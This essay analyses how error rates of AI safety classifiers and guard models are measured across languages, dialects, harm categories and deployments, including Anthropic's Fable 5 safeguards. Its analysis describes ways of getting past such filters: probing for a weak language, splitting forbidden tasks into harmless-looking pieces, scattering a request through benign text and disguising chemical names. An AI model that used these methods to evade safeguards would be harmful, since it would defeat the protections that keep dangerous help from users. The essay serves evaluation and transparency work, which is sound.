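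A filter might react to any unusual spelling rather than to dialect itself. To check this, Kim and colleagues added random spelling mistakes to the standard descriptions until CLIP's numerical representation of the text had moved as far as it did for the dialect version. These mistakes barely changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate, while Chicano English raised it by 28 points. The control is less conclusive for OpenAI's service. Jamaican English lowered its detection of harmful descriptions by 4.6 points and spelling mistakes alone lowered it by 2.8, so unfamiliar spelling may account for more than half of the drop.

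Error rates differ between identity groups mostly in false alarms. Sabadin and colleagues review several older audits. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when the tweets were in African American English or came from self-identified African Americans. A 2021 audit found that a widely used toxicity service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

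Sabadin and colleagues' tests suggest that classifiers react to particular words. The small version of Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of harmless English statements in which people used a slur for their own group in a friendly or proud way. A keyword list they tested caught implicit hate largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false alarms.

### Harm categories

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) compared three guard models' verdicts with human judgements of 1,440 answers that Arabic chatbots had given to harmful requests. The sample had 20 answers for each combination of 12 harm categories and six varieties of Arabic used in the requests, and people judged 610 of the answers unsafe. The chatbots answered in standard Arabic 98.5% of the time, so the test shows how guards handle different harms, but not how they handle dialect.

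The table gives miss rates for all answers and for five of the categories. The false alarm rates for Qwen3Guard follow from its published accuracy and detection rates.

| Category | Unsafe answers | Qwen3Guard misses | Qwen3Guard false alarms | Llama Guard 4 misses | PolyGuard misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 610 | 11% | 18% | 77% | 93% |
| Hate | 42 | 10% | 28% | 95% | 83% |
| Intellectual property | 69 | 17% | 6% | 58% | 99% |
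| Indiscriminate weapons | 63 | 13% | 9% | 67% | 90% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 33 | 12% | 36% | 61% | 91% |
| Defamation | 43 | 19% | 1% | 84% | 98% |

Each category has so few unsafe answers that chance could account for most of the differences in Qwen3Guard's miss rate. Its false alarm rate varies much more, from 1% for defamation to 36% for child sexual exploitation. Llama Guard 4 is clearly worse on hate than on intellectual property, while PolyGuard is clearly worse on intellectual property, so an attacker who practises on one guard may not discover another's weak categories. Flagging an answer only when at least two of the three guards flag it doesn't help either. This rule missed 71.5% of the unsafe answers, because the two weaker guards usually both miss the ones Qwen3Guard catches.

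These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Abdelnasser and colleagues chose the sample so that about half of the answers had been flagged by at least one guard. Unflagged answers are much more common in ordinary use, and some of them are unsafe, so miss rates there are probably higher than in the table and false alarm rates lower.

Attackers can choose a language more freely than a harm category. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can ask for them in Arabic, but has no use for an answer about copyright. Differences between categories therefore matter most for deciding which miss rates a developer should report separately.

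### Inputs that a classifier never receives

A guard that accepts only text cannot check requests sent as images. It blocks none of them, so its miss rate on these requests is 100% and its false alarm rate is zero. Changing the threshold or training on more text would not fix this. Some guards, including Llama Guard 4, accept both text and images.

The same thing can happen within text. The Hindi entries in Sabadin and colleagues' keyword list are in Devanagari script, but the Hindi test cases are in Latin script, so the list matched nothing. It missed 100% of the hateful statements and flagged 0% of the harmless ones, its lowest false positive rate in any language.

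*HaloGuard 1.0* screens only the user's request. It doesn't read the model's answer, retrieved documents or the output of an agent's tools, so a harmless-looking request can still lead to a harmful answer. A published error rate for such a guard covers only requests, and the rest of the system needs its own tests.

A guard that classifies both requests and answers may be much better at one than the other. In Arabic, PolyGuard missed 16% of implicit hate in Sabadin and colleagues' test, which presented each statement as a user's request, and 83% of the hateful answers in Abdelnasser and colleagues' test. The texts and definitions differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the type of input, but a good result on requests doesn't show that a guard will do well on answers.

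### Thin training data

Developers often attribute a classifier's poor performance in a language to a lack of training data, but a shortage of harmful examples doesn't seem to explain the weak results in Indic and Southeast Asian languages that *HaloGuard 1.0* reports. The paper suggests that it does, because harmful examples make up 28.7% and 30.1% of the training data for these groups, compared with 45.4% for English. It calls these the lowest shares in the training data, but its own breakdown shows lower shares for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%) and for the European and Semitic group (26.7%), and the guard does much better in both. A shortage of harmful examples would also probably cause misses, whereas the main problem is false alarms.

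The amount of training data doesn't explain the gap either. Indic languages average about 1.3% of the training records each, the same as languages in the European and Semitic group. The underlying language model may know Hindi and Thai less well, or the translations may be worse, but the published results aren't enough to tell which.

An earlier version of the guard gives clearer evidence that training data can cause such errors. The team had translated only the harmful examples into other languages, so the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It scored the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The team then translated harmless examples too, which reduced the problem. Script alone can't explain the remaining errors, since the false alarm rate for Chinese, Japanese and Korean is about the same as for English.

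To test the effect of training data, Kim and colleagues retrained the small language model behind NSFW-T on different mixtures of standard and dialect descriptions, keeping the total number fixed. After training on standard English alone, the model had an average accuracy of 95%, but only 68% in the worst combination of dialect and label. Its false alarm rates for the dialects differed from the rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. This difference fell to 5.2 points when dialect made up 0.5% of the training data, and to 0.1 points at 1%, or roughly 40 descriptions.

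The large improvement from so few examples is encouraging, but the test was easy. The harmful and harmless descriptions came from different collections, which a model can tell apart by style, and the same language model wrote the dialect versions for both training and testing. With balanced training data, the classifier was right almost 100% of the time, which no filter achieves on real traffic. The results with little or no dialect data also varied a lot between training runs.

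### Do the tests create the gaps?

A filter's measured error rates will differ between languages even if its true error rates are the same. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a filter with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. The gap between the best and worst measured rates averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language and 4.6 points with 400. A tester needs about 200 cases per language to have a good chance of noticing that one language's error rate is 10 points worse than the rest.

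The larger Qwen3Guard's miss rates differed by 68.6 points between the best and worst languages, while the paper estimates that chance alone would produce a gap of about 23.5 points. The chance figure is large because many test cases share a template, and each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate. For both Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, the gap in false alarm rates was no larger than expected by chance. PolyGuard's high false alarm rate in Arabic may therefore be partly due to chance, although the paper treats it as evidence that one language can have high rates of both kinds of error.

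Translation is a more serious objection. Translation models sometimes refuse to translate harmful requests or make them milder. If a guard then passes a request that has become harmless, the study wrongly counts a miss. The problem may well be worst in the languages that models handle least well, which would produce the pattern that the studies report. Automatic checks can also fail in these languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a model tested as a check on whether translations had kept their harmful intent rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that a manual review found accurate.

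This objection can't explain the largest gaps in miss rates, because native speakers wrote or checked Sabadin and colleagues' cases, and Khan and colleagues translated their requests by hand. The objection is stronger against Kim and colleagues, who had no native speakers check the dialect versions. They translated them all back into standard English and found that the meaning and toxicity had hardly changed, but back-translation can't show whether anyone would write that way. For Hindi and Thai in the *HaloGuard 1.0* results, milder translations would lead to more misses, not more false alarms, though garbled translations of harmless requests could still set off the filter.

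Writing separate cases in each language can make the cases harder in one language than in another. In French, for example, native speakers judged 55% of the supposedly harmless statements to be hateful, so many of the guards' false alarms in that language are probably reasonable.

Wrong labels can distort miss rates badly. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed 1,420 apparent errors on English benchmarks and concluded that 77% of the misses were harmless requests mislabelled as harmful, such as "Tell me a joke about men". Only 3% of the false alarms were labelling mistakes. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The review used HaloGuard's own policy to judge the labels, so another developer might disagree with some of the corrections.

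Labelling mistakes don't explain why a guard does worse in one language than another on a translated benchmark. The translations keep the original labels, so a mislabelled joke counts as a miss in both Thai and English. Wrong labels could account for a miss rate of a few per cent in all languages, but not for the difference between a false alarm rate of 22% in English and 68% in Hindi.

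## What published error rates let an outsider conclude

Anyone can download most of the guard models in these studies and test them in any language. But only the developers of the largest commercial chatbots can see their filters' scores, traffic and full attack test results, so outsiders have to rely mostly on the developers' own figures to know how often these filters fail. The meaning of each figure depends on its denominator, the set of inputs over which the developer counted.

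### Flags on live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's filters against weapons requests. On traffic from Claude.ai, the company's chatbot website, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points over the rate at which the chatbot already refused on its own.

The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported for the 2026 successor measures something slightly different from the 0.38%. They ran the new filter on live traffic in a shadow deployment, without blocking anything, and counted how often it flagged a request. The 0.05% therefore includes flags on requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway, which the 0.38% excludes. If anything, this makes the newer filter look worse than it is.

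Neither figure is strictly a false alarm rate, since both include harmful requests that the filter was right to stop. But every false alarm is a flag, so

false alarm rate ≤ flag rate / (1 − π),

where π is again the share of requests that are harmful. As π is tiny on ordinary traffic, an outsider can conclude that the newer filter wrongly flags at most about one in 2,000 harmless requests. The flag rate tells us nothing about misses.

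We can also infer little about particular users from the average false alarm rate. Sharma and colleagues reported false alarm rates of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 26.05% on chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level set. By the e/d bound, 26.05% is compatible with an average of 0.38% as long as such questions make up less than about 1.5% of the traffic. A chemist who asks only such questions would have about one in four refused, nearly 70 times the average rate.

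### Failures under attack

Sharma and colleagues also reported that the guarded chatbot refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the filters. This implies a miss rate under 5% on that test's mixture of attacks. The attacks differed from those in the training data, but an attacker could use yet another mixture.

The paper's best-known result is that people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a filter without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. The 0.38% belongs to a later version that refused far fewer requests than the prototype they attacked, so the two results don't show that one filter was both robust and unobtrusive. Cunningham and colleagues' figures are easier to combine, because the 0.05% and their 1,700 hours of attacks concern the same final system.

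For three earlier designs, they also reported how many serious vulnerabilities attackers found per thousand queries. A vulnerability counted as serious if a single attack method got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
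| One filter that reads each answer together with its request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| The same idea in two stages, with a cheap filter first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |

The denominator of these rates includes every query the attackers sent, even failed experiments and small variations on them, so a rate of about one in 100,000 is not the filter's miss rate. If the attackers had sent twice as many hopeless queries, the rate would have halved without any change to the filter.

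The counts are also too small to rank the designs. Even if the designs in the first two rows were equally easy to break, there would be about a one-in-four chance of finding two or fewer of their 15 vulnerabilities in the newer one. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

A count of misses also weights all harmful answers equally, although some attacks make the answers much less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two methods of disguising requests and answers, using general science questions. One lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4, the model behind the filter, from 74% to 32%, and the other lowered it to 49%. Someone following a recipe with many steps may fail with answers this inaccurate. However, the difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that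 reduce accuracy less.

### The case of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. Classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. When one fired, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would normally answer instead. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic put these fallbacks at less than 5% of sessions on average and said they would sometimes affect harmless requests.

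This rate is per session, and a session can contain many requests. If each request in a session of 20 has an independent 0.25% chance of causing a fallback, just under 5% of sessions will contain at least one. The 5% is therefore not comparable with the 0.05% above. It is also an average across all sessions, so every session about biology could contain a fallback if those sessions make up less than 5% of the total.

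One safeguard, which limited help with developing frontier language models, at first gave users no notice when it acted. Anthropic estimated in the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent 0.1% of the traffic, it could affect up to 30% of their requests. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologized, made the safeguard visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Outsiders can't count interventions they can't see, so this change matters for anyone who wants to check the developer's figures.

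#### What outside testers found

Several organizations that rank AI models ran into the visible safeguards. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected their results. The table compares these with Anthropic's own figure.

| Inputs | Measured by | Share refused or passed to the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | Anthropic | under 5% |
| Ten tests of useful tasks | Artificial Analysis | about 8% |
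| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks | its evaluators | about 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI | nearly 100% |

All four figures can be correct, because each describes a different population. An outsider can work out another figure from Vals AI's scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong. The difference comes entirely from refused questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least 37% of the questions.

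*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a smaller test that breaks down the blocks by subject. The testers took the first 15 questions in each of eight MMLU subjects and sent each one separately to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 of the same questions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards and not from the test setup. The last column gives the range of underlying rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

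| Subject | Blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45% to 92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27% to 79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 22% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% to 8% |

The filter blocked 15 out of 15 school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes. This is enough to show that it blocked most school biology, because a filter with a true block rate of 78% would have only a 2.5% chance of blocking 15 in a row.

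The sample is too small for finer comparisons. The testers highlight that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, which is presumably its target. If both subjects had the same underlying rate, all four unblocked questions would fall in virology about 5% of the time, and in the same subject, whichever it was, about 10% of the time. The intervals also treat the first 15 questions in a subject as a random sample, which they may not be. The testers warn that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so the results describe the classifiers only as they were when tested.

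All of these questions were harmless, so the test measured only false alarms. A filter this broad probably also catches nearly every plain request about dangerous biology. But an attacker can disguise a request as, say, a programming task, and blocking questions about giraffes is no evidence that the filter would catch the disguised request.

#### Changes in July and August

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access to both for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. When access returned on July 1, Fable 5 had a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99%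 of cases.

This is a miss rate of under 1%, but only for a single technique that the developer already knew and had trained the classifier to stop. An outsider can't infer anything from it about techniques that nobody has reported. The company also acknowledged, without giving a number, that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic said in the same announcement that so many harmless requests were affected because it had made its "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin consists of requests that are probably harmless but that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the blocking boundary then reaches requests in the margin, which are unlikely to do harm.

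In August, Anthropic said that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. It had since rewritten the rules for the classifier and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

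The 85% reduction is relative to the number of fallbacks before the update, so we can't derive the new false alarm rate from it. The reduction is also uneven. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now mostly get through, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. Suppose 10 of every 100 earlier fallbacks came from professional requests of the kind Anthropic still blocks. The 15 fallbacks remaining after the update would then include all 10 of the professional ones and only 5 of the other 90, which is a 94% reduction for ordinary users and no reduction for professional biologists.

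An outsider also can't tell whether the update let more harmful requests through. If Anthropic had only raised the threshold, misses would have stayed the same or increased. Retraining can make a classifier better at separating harmful from harmless requests, and then both kinds of error can fall. Anthropic says that the new classifier is better at telling the two apart and that it still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Miss rates from before and after the update, measured on the same requests, would show whether misses increased.

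Anthropic sometimes uses "false positive" only for flags on things that the classifier is not meant to block. A flag on a vaccine researcher's harmless question about a virus does not count, because the classifier is meant to block that question. A developer can therefore lower this false positive rate just by widening the list of things to block.

### What a system card breaks down

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1. On November 9 it released version 5.2 of both models, again with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable only. The September card is a good example of how much detail an outsider gets, because it is more than 200 pages long and reports separate tests of the classifiers and of the model behind them.

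Anthropic reports the share of harmful examples that its cybersecurity classifiers flagged, pooled over all categories of cyber harm. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" this test, so they caught practically every example. The accompanying description doesn't give the number of examples or their languages, and it doesn't cover biology or any other kind of harm.

The tests of the model are much broader. Anthropic sent it harmful and harmless requests on 16 areas of its usage policy, written in English, Mandarin Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Russian, French or Korean. It ran the tests once through the API (the interface for software developers) without special instructions, and once with the instructions the model receives on Claude.ai. The table converts the published rates into failure rates.

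| Test | Failures on the API | Failures on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all areas | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Harmless requests, all areas | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child safety, single harmful requests | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single risky requests | 0.70% | 0% |
| Child safety, whole conversations | 16% | 0% |
| Suicide and self-harm, whole conversations | 40% | 6% |

The API and Claude.ai are strata too, and an attacker can choose between them. The failure rate for harmful requests is 11 times as high on the API as on Claude.ai. Conversations make an even larger difference than single requests, but the two kinds of test have different grading rules and the conversation figures are uncertain (40% has a margin of 14 points either way). The tests are also strict, and many of the failures in the first row were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical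 detail.

The error rates are averages over all the languages. If each language had the same number of requests, the API average of 5.33% would allow a failure rate of 37% in one language and none in the others. On Claude.ai, the highest possible rate in one language would be 3.3%. There are 112 combinations of policy area and language, and if each had the same number of requests, the model could have failed on every request in five of them on the API.

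The card contains clues about the weak areas. On the API, Fable 5.1's failure rate was 1.67 points higher than that of Anthropic's previous release, Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic says most of this gap came from requests about illegal substances. If these made up a sixteenth of all requests, Fable 5.1's failure rate on them must have been at least 13 points above Opus 5's. For long conversations, Anthropic reports separate results for several kinds of harm and says the model did worse than its predecessor on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. By contrast, Astroware AI, a much smaller developer, published both error rates for each of six language groups.

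#### Why the figures don't combine

The figures in the table don't show what an outsider would most like to know, which is how often a harmful request gets past the whole system, because Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the deployed product. Multiplying the model's failure rate by a classifier's gives the right answer only if the two fail independently. Suppose the model answers 5% of harmful requests in some area and a classifier misses 1% of them. If these failures are independent, 0.05% of the requests get past both. If the model answers every request that the classifier misses, 1% get past both, which is 20 times as many.

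Even a perfect record on single requests would not rule out harm. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack the cybersecurity safeguards, split some forbidden tasks into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Fable 5.1 helped with the pieces, but none of these requests counts as a miss because Anthropic's policy allows each one by itself. In four sessions, the testers obtained a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without help from Fable 5.1.

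#### Who gets blocked

The card comes closest to a breakdown by type of user in its tests of defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from earlier models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many each classifier would block. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. The card reports no similar result for students, doctors or biologists.

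Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so a gap between their scores is another clue to how often the safeguards step in. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, pointed out a footnote in Anthropic's launch material about Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 because of its cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A safeguard can only lower the score on tasks where it steps in, so unless chance accounts for part of the gap, the safeguards stepped in on at least 5% of these tasks. This minimum is more informative for programmers than an average over all sessions.

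### How many test cases it takes

An outsider who doesn't trust the published figures can try to measure a miss rate directly. Suppose a tester sends n harmful requests of some kind and the filter catches them all. If the true miss rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So the tester needs 299 catches in a row to show, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%.

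To show that the miss rate is below 1% in each of 20 languages, the tester has to allow for 20 chances of being misled by luck. Dividing the 5% by 20 leaves 0.25% for each language, which requires 597 catches in a row per language, or 11,940 in total. Testing every combination of 20 languages and 20 topics this way requires 895 catches in a row per combination, or 358,000 in total.

A good filter can easily fail such a test. One that misses 0.5% of requests, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of catching 299 in a row. A filter that misses one request in 10,000 in every language has about a 30% chance of catching all 11,940. Testers can make this kind of failure less likely by allowing a few misses in a larger sample. For a single language, one miss in 473 requests also supports a rate below 1%.

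Published attack tests are much smaller than this. Gray Swan, another of Anthropic's outside testers, had an automated attacker try to extract useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use cybersecurity questions. The attacker succeeded on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Zero successes in 100 supports a success rate below 3% for that attacker on similar harmful questions. The result is still useful because the attacker could keep trying on each question, whereas most miss rates are based on single attempts.

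An outsider can roughly estimate the sample sizes in Anthropic's card from its margins of error. If the margin of 0.73 points on the 5.33% failure rate is an ordinary 95% interval for independent requests, it corresponds to about 3,600 requests, or 32 for each combination of policy area and language. A perfect score on 32 requests only supports a failure rate below 9%. (The margin for Claude.ai corresponds to about 28,000 requests, though this figure may count several answers to the same request.) Separate results for all 112 combinations would therefore be noisy, which is a fair reason for a developer to pool them. Noise doesn't explain why the card has no separate rates for the seven languages, since each would rest on about 500 requests.

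### Error rates by language in EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some online services to report the accuracy of their content moderation classifiers by language. Article 15 requires most services that moderate content to publish regular reports, which must include indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of any automated tools they use. Article 42 requires very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to break these indicators down by each official EU language.

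The Act sets no minimum accuracy or method for measuring it, so the denominator matters here too. Suppose a platform's software removes 1,000 posts in some language, users appeal 50 of the removals and the platform reverses 20. The platform could report an error rate of 2%. But some of the other 950 removals may also have been wrong, and the calculation leaves out harmful posts that the software missed. The 2% is also a share of removals, not of harmless posts, so it will change with the amount of harmful content even if the software stays the same.

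Showing a miss rate below 1% in all 24 official EU languages would take 615 harmful posts per language, with none missed. A large platform can easily find that many in German but may struggle in a rarer language such as Maltese. The reporting duty doesn't cover languages such as Arabic, Turkish and Russian, which millions of people in the EU speak, because they are not official EU languages. An attacker who knows the reporting rules could reasonably guess that platforms pay less attention to those languages.

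### Should developers publish their weak strata?

One objection to publishing detailed error rates is that attackers can read them too. In the earlier worked example, where the filter missed 40% of harmful requests in one language, a table of miss rates by language would cut an attacker's expected number of attempts from 100 to 2.5.

Developers already withhold information for this reason. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method to protect the system, and Anthropic redacted the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One of its four criteria is how easily someone can obtain the technique. Widely known techniques score higher, so publishing a weakness makes it more severe by that criterion.

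However, an attacker can easily find a weak language without a table. The attacker could send five harmful requests in each of 20 languages, 100 in all. If the classifier misses 40% of harmful requests in the weak language, the chance that at least one of the five gets through is 92%. On average, about one of the other 19 languages will also let a request through by chance, and a few more attempts will distinguish it from the weak one. An outsider who wants to show that no language is weak needs 11,940 requests. Secrecy therefore hinders honest testers much more than attackers, who only have to find one weak language.

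How much secrecy slows attackers down depends on what happens to those 100 requests. If the developer bans an account at the first harmful request it catches, the attacker will lose about 97 accounts during the search, which is a real obstacle. If the filter's weights are public, attackers can search on their own computers and secrecy doesn't slow them down. Attackers may also learn something from harmless requests, which carry no risk of a ban under a sensible policy. For hate speech, Qwen3Guard had both its lowest false alarm rate and its highest miss rate in Hindi.

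People with harmless requests also lose out if nobody publishes these figures. Someone who writes in Thai can't tell whether a filter blocks 5% or 60% of ordinary requests in that language, and neither can a company that wants to sell a product in Thailand. Independent reviewers have little to work with either. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published by the Norwegian research centre Simula, compared the card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with those of OpenAI and Google, and looked at how transparent and verifiable they were. It did not evaluate the models themselves.

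Developers can publish more without showing attackers where a classifier is weakest. A developer could state the highest miss rate among 20 languages and the number of test cases, without naming the language. Buyers would then know whether the worst rate is, say, 3% or 40%, but attackers would still have to search for the language. NIST goes further for face recognition and names the best and worst of its 50 demographic groups, although this also shows impostors where the algorithms are weakest.

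A developer could also give the full table to a trusted tester. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the July update, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That is reassuring, but it doesn't include an error rate, and the public knows of it only through Anthropic. A statement from the center itself, listing the strata it examined and the number of cases in each, would be more useful.

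Developers can also publish a weakness after they have fixed it, as people who find software vulnerabilities commonly do. Cunningham and colleagues described two kinds of attack that had worked against Anthropic's older filters, along with a new filter designed to catch them. In one, attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long, benign text and had the model put them together. In the other, they had the model replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words, so that a filter that checked only the answer could not detect that it was harmful.

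Publishing error rates for languages and broad topics seems better to me than keeping them secret, because an attacker would try these first. Narrow combinations and particular wordings are harder to guess, so it makes sense to keep those private until the developer has fixed them.
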